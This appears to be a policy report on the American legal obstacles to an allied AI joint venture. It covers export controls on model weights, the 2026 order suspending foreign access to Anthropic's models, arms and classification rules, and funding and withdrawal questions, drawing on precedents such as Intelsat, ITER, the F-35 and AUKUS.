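The permission a venture needs depends on the model. The Commerce Department controls civilian technology with possible military uses, and the State Department controls weapons and the technical data behind them. Officials need separate authority to show classified information to foreigners. In December 2026 an American company could probably send the weights of an ordinary commercial model to a close ally without a licence. The government could change that immediately with a letter, as it did to Anthropic in June.

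### Exports inside the United States

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the President broad power over exports of civilian technology that could have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises this power through the Export Administration Regulations, which include a list of controlled items. An exporter looks up the item and the destination to find out whether a licence is required. Most items not on the list can go to an ally without one.

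Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, known as a deemed export. If a company in California shows it to a Japanese engineer in the same office, the regulations treat this as an export to Japan. The rule is based on the engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, and it does not apply to foreigners who have green cards, refugee status or asylum. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that the rule can cover foreign employees and contractors who use a controlled model only indirectly, for instance through company software that sends their requests to the model.

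The venture itself could also count as a foreign person, because the regulations include international organisations in that category. If the venture had the same legal form as the later Intelsat, an American laboratory might need a licence to deliver controlled weights to the venture's datacentre in Texas. Congress could prevent this by exempting the venture by name in the statute that approved it.

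### The control on model weights

BIS first added model weights to its export control list in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The control covered only "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. That threshold is a tenth of the one in MacAskill's draft treaty. BIS did not think any existing model met the conditions yet.

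The control did not apply to published weights, or to unpublished models that had used less training than the most powerful published one. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they release them, so controlling published weights would have achieved little.

For all other models, exporters needed a licence to send the weights to any country, unless an exception applied. BIS would presume that it should refuse a licence, except for exports to the 18 friendly places listed in Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). These include all eight of the other founders in MacAskill's design. His venture would therefore have started with a presumption of approval, but it would still have had to apply for licences or qualify for an exception.

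The rule could also apply to models trained abroad on American chips. If the venture had trained a model in Britain on chips covered by the regulations, it could have needed an American licence to send the weights to Japan. The United States would have kept legal control over such transfers even without a vote on the venture's board.

Most of the requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes continuing uncertainty about which parts were still valid. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed the control on weights and its extension to models trained abroad.

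The new rule mainly covers chips. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a datacentre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A venture that sold spare capacity from a datacentre in Germany would have to check who its customers were and who owned them. If it could not provide this information, the exporter would be presumed under the regulations to have known about a prohibited use.

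BIS may have exceeded its authority here. It used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it this power. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so its details may change.

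### The letter to Anthropic

The government could still stop a transfer after the control on weights was removed. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

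The government was worried about a method Amazon had found for getting around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos to some "trusted partners", according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (CNA, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

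Allied governments were among those cut off. Australian security agencies had gained access to a preview of Mythos only two weeks before the order, and they still had not regained it in early July, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI*. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes and to AUKUS, its defence partnership with Britain and the United States, but neither membership prevented the cutoff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

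The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Lutnick cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation on military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it unprecedented to impose a worldwide requirement on those grounds. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, contrary to three BIS opinions that companies had relied on for years. An American customer with staff in Canada sued.

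Challenging an export control decision in court is difficult because the 2018 Act exempts most such decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order goes beyond the statute or violates the Constitution. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections.

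National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that the letter never appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. For allies, this is more worrying than a published rule with known thresholds, because they could spend billions on a joint model and suddenly lose access to it without seeing the order. If Congress approves a venture by statute, the statute should require the department to consult the other members before restricting their access, except in a defined emergency. It should also make emergency orders expire within a few weeks.

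### Models for the armed forces

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 covers weapons, military equipment and the information needed to make or use them. The State Department applies it through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the rules that hampered Intelsat's staff. These regulations are stricter than the Commerce Department's in several ways. For example, the State Department considers every citizenship a person holds or has ever held, so a British engineer born in Iran could need an approval that a colleague born in Leeds would not.

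These rules also cover assistance, so an American researcher who advises a foreign ministry on designing a weapon provides a "defense service", even without handing over any files. The researcher's employer normally needs the State Department's advance approval for a contract with the foreign organisation, called a technical assistance agreement. Congress must receive notice of the largest deals and can pass a resolution to block them.

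The State Department's list of weapons does not name general-purpose AI models. The arms rules also cover software directly related to a listed weapon, so they would almost certainly apply to a version trained specifically to guide missiles, but probably not to a model that writes code for both soldiers and accountants. If it is unclear whether the rules cover a model, the developer can ask the State Department for a formal ruling.

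A venture should therefore build any military version separately, with its own staff and computers. Otherwise, the arms rules could start to apply to meetings and shared files that previously needed no licence.

### Showing secrets to another government

Even with an export licence, the United States can share classified information with a foreign government only if an official with authority over the information approves its release to that government. The executive branch makes these decisions under its National Disclosure Policy, which sets limits for each country and type of military information. An interagency committee considers exceptions.

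The official has to find that the disclosure fits American foreign and defence policy, that it benefits the United States, and that the other government will protect the information about as well as the United States does. A security agreement with that government makes the finding on protection easier. Britain has had one since 1961 and Japan since 2007. These agreements set rules for protecting information but do not guarantee that any will be shared.

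In MacAskill's design, the United States might have to decide separately whether to share with each of eight foreign governments. An American official might approve a model for Canada and refuse it for South Korea. The venture would then have to give some founders a less sensitive version or limit all of them to what the least trusted member could receive.

Under the executive order on classification, the government can classify information only if it owns or controls the information, or if the information was produced by or for the government. It therefore cannot classify a private company's model simply because the model is dangerous. Officials could more easily classify a model that a company trained for the American participant under a secret contract.

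### The 1958 atomic agreement

Congress has sometimes changed the law so that an ally could receive more technical data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had cut Britain off from American nuclear information. President Eisenhower signed amendments to the law on 2 July 1958, and the United States and Britain signed a defence agreement the next day. The agreement took effect on 4 August, after Congress had a chance to reject it.

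The amendments let the United States give weapon designs only to an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Only Britain, which had tested a true hydrogen bomb in 1957, qualified at the time.

Britain received American design information and adapted an American warhead for its own use. It also bought a complete submarine reactor, which powered its first nuclear submarine, HMS *Dreadnought*. A 1959 amendment to the agreement allowed the transfer of non-nuclear weapon parts and nuclear material. Britain sent plutonium to the United States and received enriched uranium and tritium in return.

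The United States still could not give Britain a finished nuclear weapon, so Britain had to make its own warheads. Britain also could not pass American secrets to another country without permission. The agreement has lasted for more than 65 years, and in 2024 the two governments agreed to make its last temporary provisions permanent.

Requiring an ally to have already made substantial progress would work badly for AI. The requirement reduces the danger of spreading a technology, because the ally already has much of it. But an ally that could train a frontier model alone would have less need for the venture, and one that contributed money and chipmaking machines but had not made such progress would get nothing. It would be better to require the ally to have secure datacentres that American inspectors had tested.

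### The F-35 and its source code

The F-35 fighter is closer to a joint venture, because the allies helped pay to develop it. Britain promised about $2 billion, and seven other countries promised smaller amounts. They joined by signing memoranda with the Defense Department in 2001 and 2002, and signed another on production and later upgrades in 2006 and 2007. Section 27 of the Arms Export Control Act lets the department share the costs of such projects with allies after notifying Congress, so no treaty was necessary.

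The memoranda did not replace export licences. In 2002 the State Department gave Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, an umbrella authorization that let it and its American suppliers share some unclassified data with many foreign companies. More sensitive transfers still needed separate approval. An AI venture would benefit from similar permission for routine research, since applying for a licence each time an engineer joined a project would be slow.

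The partners received aircraft, representatives in the programme's office and a chance to compete for contracts. British companies make about 15% of each aircraft by value. But the United States kept the source code for the plane's software. Britain's defence procurement minister, Paul Drayson, warned in 2006 that Britain would not buy the aircraft unless it could operate and maintain them independently. Britain signed the next memorandum that December after receiving assurances. In 2009, a Pentagon official confirmed that no partner would get the code.

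Britain could still fly its F-35s, but it depended on the United States for major software changes. Members of an AI venture might similarly get a copy of the model's weights but not the training code or data. They could run and adapt the model but would struggle to build its successor. Allies that want the code and data should ask for them before they pay, because they will have less bargaining power afterward.

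### The AUKUS exemptions

AUKUS shows how long it can take to turn a political promise into legal permission. Australia, Britain and the United States announced the partnership in September 2021, with plans including nuclear-powered submarines for Australia and joint work on technologies such as AI.

Britain and Australia had already tried to use treaties to avoid arms licensing. Each signed a defence trade treaty with the United States in 2007, but the Senate did not consent until 2010. Congress also had to pass a law to put the treaties into effect, and the State Department had to write new regulations. The British treaty came into force in 2012 and the Australian one in 2013. Companies made little use of either, partly because the conditions were complicated.

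For AUKUS, Congress used the defence authorization act of December 2023 to tell the State Department to exempt Britain and Australia from most arms licences if it found that their export controls were comparable to America's. Australia tightened its law to meet this test. The Commerce Department removed many of its licence requirements for both countries in April 2024, and the State Department's exemption began on 1 September, almost three years after AUKUS was announced.

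The exemption covers only transfers within the three countries, between organisations that meet its registration and approval rules. It also excludes a long list of technologies, including much of what is used in missiles and naval nuclear propulsion. Australia has access to submarine reactors through a separate agreement under the Atomic Energy Act, and will not get nuclear weapons. The 2023 act allows the sale of up to three American submarines, but the President must first certify that losing them will not weaken the US Navy.

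Five of the eight allied founders in MacAskill's design are outside AUKUS and have no comparable exemption: Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea. Canada is also outside AUKUS but has its own exemptions. Congress could extend the AUKUS test to these five, but some might have to change their own export laws first. The founders should begin this legal work during negotiations, since it could easily take longer than training the first model.

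### Foreign owners and classified work

A company needs a facility clearance before it can do classified work for the US government. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles most clearances, examines whether foreigners own, control or could influence the company. It asks about any foreign holding of 5% or more, as well as foreign directors, loans and income.

Foreign ownership does not automatically rule a company out. If a foreign investor has a small stake and no right to a board seat, a formal resolution by the board may be enough. A foreign owner with a controlling stake can sign a special security agreement, which lets it have representatives on the board but makes cleared American directors and managers responsible for security. BAE Systems, the British arms manufacturer, runs its large American subsidiary this way. For the most sensitive work, the owner may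 have to transfer its voting rights to American citizens whom the government approves.

The rules are stricter for a company controlled by a foreign government. A separate law bars the Defense Department from giving it a contract that requires top secret or certain other highly sensitive information, unless officials grant a waiver. If allied governments together controlled the company that trained the model, that company might be unable to win such contracts. This is another reason to follow Comsat's example and give the allies their shares in the venture itself.

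Investment by allies can also trigger a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury. The committee can examine any deal that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. It can also examine smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, access to private technical information or a say in important decisions. The committee can impose conditions, and the President can block the deal.

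Investors must notify the committee before making some deals, particularly if sending the company's technology to the investor would require an export licence. Removing the control on weights may therefore have reduced the number of investments in AI laboratories that require notice. Qualifying investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand are exempt from this requirement and from reviews of smaller stakes, but not from reviews of takeovers.

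Whether the committee could review the venture also depends on the venture's form. It could review the purchase if the allies bought a stake in OpenAI. It generally could not review the venture if they founded a new American company and built its datacentres from scratch, although it could review that company's later purchase of an existing laboratory.

### Two engineers ask for the weights

Suppose a British engineer and a Japanese engineer work at the venture's site in Texas, and both ask for a copy of its newest model. Each has only one citizenship and neither has a green card. The approvals they need depend on the model's legal status:

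| Status of the model | British engineer | Japanese engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified, with no specific control | The venture's permission | The venture's permission |
| Controlled by the Commerce Department | A Commerce licence, unless an exemption for Britain or another exception applies | A Commerce licence, unless an exception applies |
| Controlled by the State Department as military technology | A State Department licence or agreement, unless the AUKUS exemption applies | A State Department licence or agreement |
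| Classified | A decision to disclose it to Britain, a valid security clearance, a need for the information and authority to export it | The same approvals, with a decision to disclose it to Japan |

The first row probably describes most commercial models in December 2026. The venture's contract with the developer might still forbid copying. The site would also have to check that neither engineer was on a government blacklist. An American employer that sponsors a foreign engineer for certain work visas must also declare whether the job involves technology that needs an export licence, so its lawyers would need to know the model's export status before the engineers arrived.

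If Commerce controlled the weights under its ordinary national security rules, the British engineer might not need a licence because of the 2024 changes, but her Japanese colleague would need one. Under the 2025 control, both would have needed a licence or an exception. A letter like the one Anthropic received could stop both from even using the model, so giving them remote access instead of a copy would not solve the problem.

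For a military model, the AUKUS exemption would be most likely to help the British engineer if she worked for an approved British organisation that had sent her to Texas. If the American site had hired her directly, it would probably need a licence for her. The Japanese engineer's employer could sign a technical assistance agreement that named the model and the work. Neither engineer could take the weights home or show them to a German colleague unless the approval covered that.

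Classification is a further obstacle because only American citizens can normally hold an American security clearance. The usual solution is for the British and Japanese governments to clear their own engineers and vouch for them to the United States. A law in force since May 2025 lets Japan clear more private-sector staff. If the site employed the engineers, it could ask for a limited access authorization, but officials grant these rarely and only up to the secret level.

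If the model's training data included secret nuclear weapon designs, the United States could share the model with the British engineer under the 1958 agreement, with officials' approval. It could not lawfully give those designs to her Japanese colleague, because Japan has never developed nuclear weapons. The venture would have to train a version for him without the designs.

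## Paying the American share

If the venture cost $100 billion a year and the United States paid 52% of it, to match the share of votes MacAskill proposes for it, the American share would be $52 billion a year. No official could promise the allies that much without Congress, which usually approves such spending one year at a time.

The allies would get more reliable payments if Congress provided several years of funding at the start, although a later Congress could take back any money the venture had not yet committed. Private investors paid the whole American share of Intelsat's early costs. Private investment could also fund part of an AI venture, but probably not most of it.

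### From a promise to a payment

Federal money for a joint project goes through several stages:

1. Congress authorizes the programme and often names a sum for each year. This releases no money.
2. Congress appropriates money, which lets an agency commit a stated amount for a stated purpose. The agency usually has to do so within one fiscal year, from 1 October to 30 September.
3. The White House budget office divides the appropriation into portions and decides when the agency can use each one.
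4. The agency obligates the money by doing something that legally binds the government to pay, such as signing a contract.
5. The Treasury pays the bills, sometimes years later.

The American budget for ITER, the international fusion project, illustrates the last two stages. According to the Energy Department's Office of Science, officials expected to obligate all of the $200 million that Congress appropriated for fiscal 2025, but they expected costs of about $245 million that year because some of the work came from earlier orders.

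The Antideficiency Act keeps officials from skipping stages. They may not spend or commit more than Congress has appropriated, or commit the government to pay before an appropriation exists, unless another law allows it. They also may not exceed the portion the budget office has released. A deliberate violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, although prosecutors seem never to have brought a case. Officials can also lose their jobs.

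An American negotiator who signed a contract to pay the AI venture $52 billion in each of the next five years would therefore break the law if Congress had appropriated only the first year's money. A promise to cover all the damage the venture's model might cause would also be unlawful. GAO, Congress's audit agency, objects to such open-ended promises because nobody can tell whether the appropriation will be large enough.

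American agreements often make payments subject to the availability of appropriated funds. Allies should take this clause seriously, because it means the United States breaks no promise if Congress provides nothing. Without the clause, the United States might violate international law by not paying, but the Treasury still could not release the money until Congress appropriated it.

Congress can make a stronger promise to pay than federal officials can. In the Affordable Care Act of 2010, it said the government "shall pay" health insurers for some of their losses, but it later refused to appropriate the money. The Supreme Court held in *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020) that the insurers could sue for about $12 billion. The Antideficiency Act did not bar their claims, because it restricts officials, not Congress. A permanent appropriation covers such court judgments,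 so Congress would not have to vote again to pay them.

A statute could make the same promise about the American share of an AI venture. But the court that hears most large claims for federal money generally cannot hear claims that depend on a treaty, so Congress would need to give the venture, or its American participant, an express right to sue.

### ITER and the yearly vote

The United States is building ITER, a large fusion reactor in southern France, with the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea. The United States has paid for its share mostly through annual appropriations.

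The Energy Policy Act of 2005 authorized American participation. Its original text, which LegalFix reproduces, barred spending on construction until the Energy Department had sent Congress the agreement, a fixed estimate of the American cost, and an explanation of how it would pay without cutting other science programmes.

The members signed the agreement in November 2006. The United States supplies one eleventh of the project and gets access to all of the research. It contributes mainly finished parts, plus some cash for the central organisation that assembles them.

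The ITER agreement took effect on 24 October 2007. Two months later, Congress appropriated about $11 million of the $160 million President Bush had requested for ITER in fiscal 2008, with nothing for building American parts. The agreement was binding and Congress had authorized the project, but neither the agreement nor the authorization provided any money.

The American project office had to slow its work and postpone orders. The other members carried on, but had to plan around parts that might arrive late and could not make Congress pay. Congress provided $124 million the following year. In fiscal 2017 and 2018 it paid for American parts but not the cash contribution.

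In 2020 Congress reaffirmed American participation and authorized a sum for most of the following years. The U.S. Code lists these sums, and Congress has recently appropriated about half the authorized amount.

| Fiscal year | Authorized | Appropriated | Share of the authorized sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $419.3 million | $240 million | 57% |
| 2025 | $415 million | $200 million | 48% |
| 2026 | $370.5 million | $170.7 million | 46% |
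| 2027 | $411.1 million | $77.5 million requested | 19% |

Congress had some reason to hesitate. In January 2008 the department expected the American share to cost between $1.45 billion and $2.2 billion. It now estimates $6.5 billion, with the last American parts due by late 2039. ITER announced in 2024 that it would not be fully operational until 2039. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026) reports that some fusion researchers doubt whether more spending is justified, given the progress of other public and private projects. An AI consortium would face this objection much sooner, because private laboratories would be competing with it from the start.

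The DOE Office of Science's *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request* proposed cutting ITER funding from $200 million to $77.5 million while the Trump administration reassessed the project. Congress more than doubled the proposed amount but again provided no new money for the cash contribution. The administration requested $77.5 million again for fiscal 2027, also with no money for the cash contribution. The Office of Management and Budget called ITER "overbudget" and wanted to spend the savings on domestic fusion technology.

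About $3.2 billion of the estimated American cost was still unfunded after the 2026 appropriation. At $77.5 million a year, paying the rest would take about 42 years. The United States is still formally a full member, but its partners cannot rely on the schedule the department has given them.

Congress understandably prefers to contribute parts rather than cash, since many of its members have voters who benefit. By 2024 the project had awarded more than $1.4 billion to American companies in 46 states. An AI venture could appeal to the same interest by letting the United States contribute computing time in American datacentres. But the venture would still need cash for its own staff and for computing elsewhere, and its members would have to agree on the value of an hour of computing.

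### Money for several years at once

Congress can reduce the uncertainty by letting an agency use an appropriation for several years, or until the money runs out. It can also pass an advance appropriation, which makes separate amounts available in later fiscal years.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $50 billion for the Commerce Department's semiconductor programmes over five years. The American share of an AI venture on the assumed scale would cost slightly more than that in one year, and $260 billion over five years.

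If Congress provided several years of funding up front, the American participant could sign long contracts for chips and electricity without breaking the Antideficiency Act. It could also pay the venture ahead of schedule. Once the money was in a joint account, Congress could not simply take it back.

Money that the participant had not yet obligated would be less secure. Congress redirected energy funds from the 2021 infrastructure law to nuclear projects, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Congress Cuts Dept of Energy Dollars, Shifts IIJA Funding*. The group had wanted Congress to cancel the money instead.

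Cancelling funds can also be easier than providing them. If the President proposes to cancel an appropriation, the Senate can agree by a simple majority under special rules that prevent a filibuster. In July 2025 it voted 51 to 48 to cancel about $9 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting. If the President and the House agreed, 51 senators could cancel the unobligated part of a venture's first appropriation, even if it had needed 60 votes to pass.

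### When a president withholds the money

A president can also refuse to spend money that Congress has appropriated, which is called impoundment. President Nixon withheld billions of dollars from programmes he disliked, and Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. Under the Act, a president who wants to cancel funds must ask Congress. The administration can withhold the money for up to 45 days while Congress is in session, and must then release it if Congress has not agreed. A president may delay spending for a few other reasons, such as preparing for emergencies, but not over a policy disagreement.

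In late August 2025, President Trump asked Congress to cancel about $4.9 billion in foreign aid, including contributions to the United Nations and other international organisations. Much of the money was due to expire when the fiscal year ended on 30 September, before the 45 days were over, so the administration could cancel it without a vote by withholding it until it expired. Critics call this tactic a pocket rescission. GAO considers it illegal because it takes the decision away from Congress. The administration replied that the Act lets a president make such a request at any time of year.

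Aid groups sued, and a federal judge ordered the administration to commit the money before it expired. On 26 September the Supreme Court suspended the order for about $4 billion while the case continued. The majority thought the 1974 Act probably prevented the groups from suing, and gave more weight to the possible harm to the President's conduct of foreign affairs than to the harm to the groups, but said it was not making a final decision on the merits. Three justices dissented. The deadline passed four days later, so the administration was able to withhold the money without a ruling that the tactic was lawful.

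This is a serious problem for an AI venture, because payments to an international body are also part of foreign affairs. The head of GAO can sue over an impoundment, but by 2025 that had happened only once, in 1975. The allies would be even less likely than the aid groups to persuade an American court to order payment.

Congress could protect the American share with three provisions:

- The money should not expire, so that a president gains nothing by waiting for the end of the fiscal year.
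- The law should set a payment date early in the year.
- The American participant should have an express right to sue for the money.

The right to sue would be more useful to a chartered company than to a government corporation, because a president could dismiss the corporation's directors before they filed a case.

### How Comsat paid for Intelsat

Comsat avoided these problems because it could pay its share without an appropriation. On 2 June 1964 it offered 10 million shares at $20 each, and investors asked for more than it had to sell. The offering raised about $196 million after expenses, according to COMSAT (1978), the company's account of its first fifteen years. Half the shares went to 163 communications carriers. A group of 385 firms sold the other half to the public, which gave Comsat more than 130,000 shareholders. Before the sale, Comsat had relied on a $5 million line of credit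 from banks.

Eleven weeks later, the founding members of Intelsat agreed to share costs they estimated at $200 million. Comsat's 61% came to $122 million, so it could pay its whole share from the stock sale and have about $74 million left for its other business.

The agreement, as published by Her Majesty's Stationery Office, also limited how much each member could owe. If Intelsat needed more than $200 million, its governing committee could ask for additional contributions, but no member had to pay them. All the signatories had to hold a special conference before total contributions could exceed $300 million. Comsat's share of $300 million would have been $183 million, nearly all the money from its stock sale.

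If a member declined to pay more, the others could take over its share of the increase, and the quotas would change to match. If the committee had raised the total to $250 million and the other members had paid all of the extra $50 million, Comsat would have contributed $122 million, or just under 49%. The promise that new members could not take away the American majority did not cover a refusal to pay.

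A limit of this kind would suit an AI venture with a federal participant. The Antideficiency Act would not prevent American officials from committing a fixed amount that Congress had already appropriated. If training cost more than expected, the United States could either pay more or accept a smaller share.

Investors in Comsat could also expect a return. Intelsat generally had to charge enough for the use of its satellites to recover their cost and compensate members for the use of their capital. It credited this money to the members in proportion to their quotas. An AI venture could sell access to its model in the same way, but its board might delay a profitable model for safety reasons or keep it from the public altogether. To accept that risk, investors would expect a higher return or ask the government to guarantee their money. A guarantee would involve Congress again, because it normally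 has to appropriate the expected cost of a federal loan guarantee in advance.

### The cost of a $100 billion consortium

MacAskill and Hadshar put Comsat's stock sale at about $2 billion in today's money. The American participant in a $100 billion consortium would need $52 billion every year, 26 times as much. The table compares that sum with others.

| Spending | Amount | How the $52 billion compares |
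|---|---|---|
| American funding for ITER, fiscal 2026 | $0.17 billion | About 300 times as much |
| The Energy Department's Office of Science, fiscal 2026 | $8.25 billion | About six times as much |
| Commerce Department chip programmes under the 2022 Act, over five years | About $50 billion | Slightly more in a single year |
| Planned capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | About $725 billion | About 7% |

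The figure for the DOE Office of Science comes from its *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The office would be a natural place to put the money, since it already pays for supercomputers and for ITER. But closing all its other programmes would cover less than a sixth of the American share, so Congress would have to provide new money while the President is asking it to spend less. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $7.14 billion for the office, and the House bill would provide $8.53 billion, according to Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

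The company figure, a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported in 2026, includes some spending that has little to do with AI. Even so, the whole consortium would cost only about a seventh of what four companies planned to spend, so $100 billion a year might not be enough to keep it at the frontier.

Private companies have this kind of money, but they are spending it on projects they control. Shareholders in the American participant would own part of a venture that has to share its technology with eight other governments and follow political instructions.

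It would probably be best for private capital to pay for the datacentres and Congress to pay for training. If the venture failed, a lender could rent a datacentre to someone else, but a half-trained model might be worth nothing. If datacentres made up 40% of the American share, Congress would still need to provide about $31 billion a year.

### How a missed payment could change the votes

If members' votes depend on how much they have paid, Congress could give up American control by appropriating too little. Suppose each member's share of the votes equals its share of all contributions so far. In the first year, the United States pays $52 billion and the allies pay $48 billion. In the second year, the allies pay $48 billion again and Congress decides how much to appropriate.

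The result depends partly on whether the allies cover the gap:

| American payment in year two | American votes if nobody covers the gap | American votes if the allies cover it |
|---|---|---|
| $52 billion | 52% | 52% |
| $44 billion | 50% | 48% |
| $26 billion | 44.8% | 39% |
| Nothing | 35.1% | 26% |

If Congress paid $44 billion, the American total would be $96 billion, equal to the allies' total. The United States would then have half the votes and could no longer pass ordinary decisions alone. If the allies covered the gap, an underpayment of only $4 billion would end the American majority.

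Losing its veto would matter more to the United States. Under MacAskill's voting rules, it can block major decisions only while it has more than a third of the votes. It would barely keep its veto if it missed the whole second payment and nobody covered the gap. If the allies covered it, the American share of votes would fall to 26%, and the allies could release the model's weights or amend the treaty over American objections. A law forbidding the American representative to agree to an amendment would no longer prevent it from passing.

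The United States has lost voting rights before for not paying its contributions. In 2011 it stopped paying UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, because American law barred funding after UNESCO admitted Palestine as a member. It lost its vote there two years later.

The allies need some penalty of this kind, or they could end up paying for a project that the United States still controls. But the rule should allow for late appropriations by Congress. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that a stopgap law kept energy agencies at the previous year's funding rate until 30 January 2026, four months into the fiscal year. If the venture had raised its budget that year, the American participant might have been unable to pay the increase until the full appropriation passed. Intelsat suspended a member's rights after three months of nonpayment, which would be too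 soon for this venture.

A one-year grace period would cover most such delays. During that year, decisions to release the weights or change the treaty should still need American consent, so that the United States would not lose its say over who gets the model because a spending bill was late. After that, the American votes could be reduced in proportion to the country's payments, and the United States could have another two years to regain them by paying what it owed with interest. Intelsat charged 6% a year on late payments. The allies should also be able to reduce the venture's budget if they do not want to cover the gap.

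## Keeping the United States in the venture

An ally that had contributed money and engineers would want to know how easily the United States could leave. A president could probably withdraw without asking Congress, and Congress could change the terms while the United States remained a member, as it did with Intelsat.

American law can make both harder but cannot rule them out, because a later Congress can repeal whatever an earlier one passed. The allies would get more protection from what they physically hold, such as datacentres and parts of the key to the model, than from an American promise to stay.

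### Who can end an agreement

The Constitution sets out how to make treaties but not how to end them. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) traces how the practice changed. In 1798 Congress passed a law declaring that four treaties with France no longer bound the United States. For most of the 19th century, Congress or the Senate usually authorized the President to give the other country notice of termination, or approved the notice afterwards. President McKinley ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on his own authority in 1899, and over the following century it became normal for presidents to act alone.

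The Supreme Court has considered the question only once. President Carter decided to end the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan when he recognised the government in Beijing, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Court ordered the case dismissed without hearing oral argument. Four justices called it a political question. Justice Lewis Powell thought the case had come too early, because Congress had not yet formally opposed the President. Only Justice William Brennan decided who was right, and he sided with Carter because of the President's power to recognise governments. That power would not help a president leave an AI venture.

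Approving the venture by statute might not protect it either. During President Trump's first term, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch normally treats as binding, considered withdrawal from NAFTA. It reasoned that a president who carries out an agreement may also use its withdrawal clause. Some lawyers and scholars disagreed at a July meeting summarised in the Brookings Institution's *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026), arguing that a president cannot repeal a statute and so cannot cancel an agreement that rests on one.

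Both views could be partly right. A president's notice of withdrawal might end American membership under international law but leave the statute in force. The American participant would then keep its charter and any money Congress had appropriated for it, but lose its seat in the venture.

### The law against leaving NATO

Congress passed its first ban on presidential withdrawal from a treaty in December 2023 because members feared that Trump would leave NATO if he returned to office. The sponsors were Senators Tim Kaine and Marco Rubio, who is now Trump's Secretary of State. The act forbids the President to suspend, end or withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty unless two thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes a law allowing it. It also bars spending federal money on a withdrawal and requires 180 days' notice to Congress.

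In April 2026 Trump said he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). The United States had not left by early November, so nobody had tested the law in court.

The main doubt about it comes from another opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' notice before any withdrawal from the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. In 2020 the administration notified the other members of its withdrawal without waiting the 120 days. The office argued that the notice requirement was unconstitutional because only the President can decide to leave a treaty. If that is correct, the NATO law is invalid too.

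The argument looks weak. The Congressional Research Service found no earlier case in which the executive branch had claimed that this power was exclusive. Most scholars of foreign relations law seem to accept that a president can withdraw from a treaty unilaterally, but only if international law permits it and Congress has not forbidden it. A president who defied the NATO law would also be in the weakest position under Jackson's test.

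PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute, sees a substantial possibility that a court would be willing to decide the question, because the Supreme Court held in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012) that judges can rule on whether a law intrudes on the President's foreign affairs powers.

Finding someone who can sue may be harder. The United States deals with NATO mostly through the executive branch, so few outsiders would suffer a direct loss from withdrawal. Participants at the Brookings meeting suggested as plaintiffs Americans who work for NATO, perhaps fewer than 100 people, and defence contractors, who would be reluctant to fight the administration. Individual members of Congress generally cannot sue over harm to Congress as a whole. One chamber might be able to, especially if the President spent money that the law had barred. Congress dropped language on authorizing such a lawsuit during final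 negotiations over the NATO law.

Several parties could sue if the United States withdrew from an AI venture. The venture's suppliers could lose contracts, and a chartered company could lose the shares and votes it had paid for. If Congress banned withdrawal, it should give the suppliers and the American participant an express right to enforce the ban.

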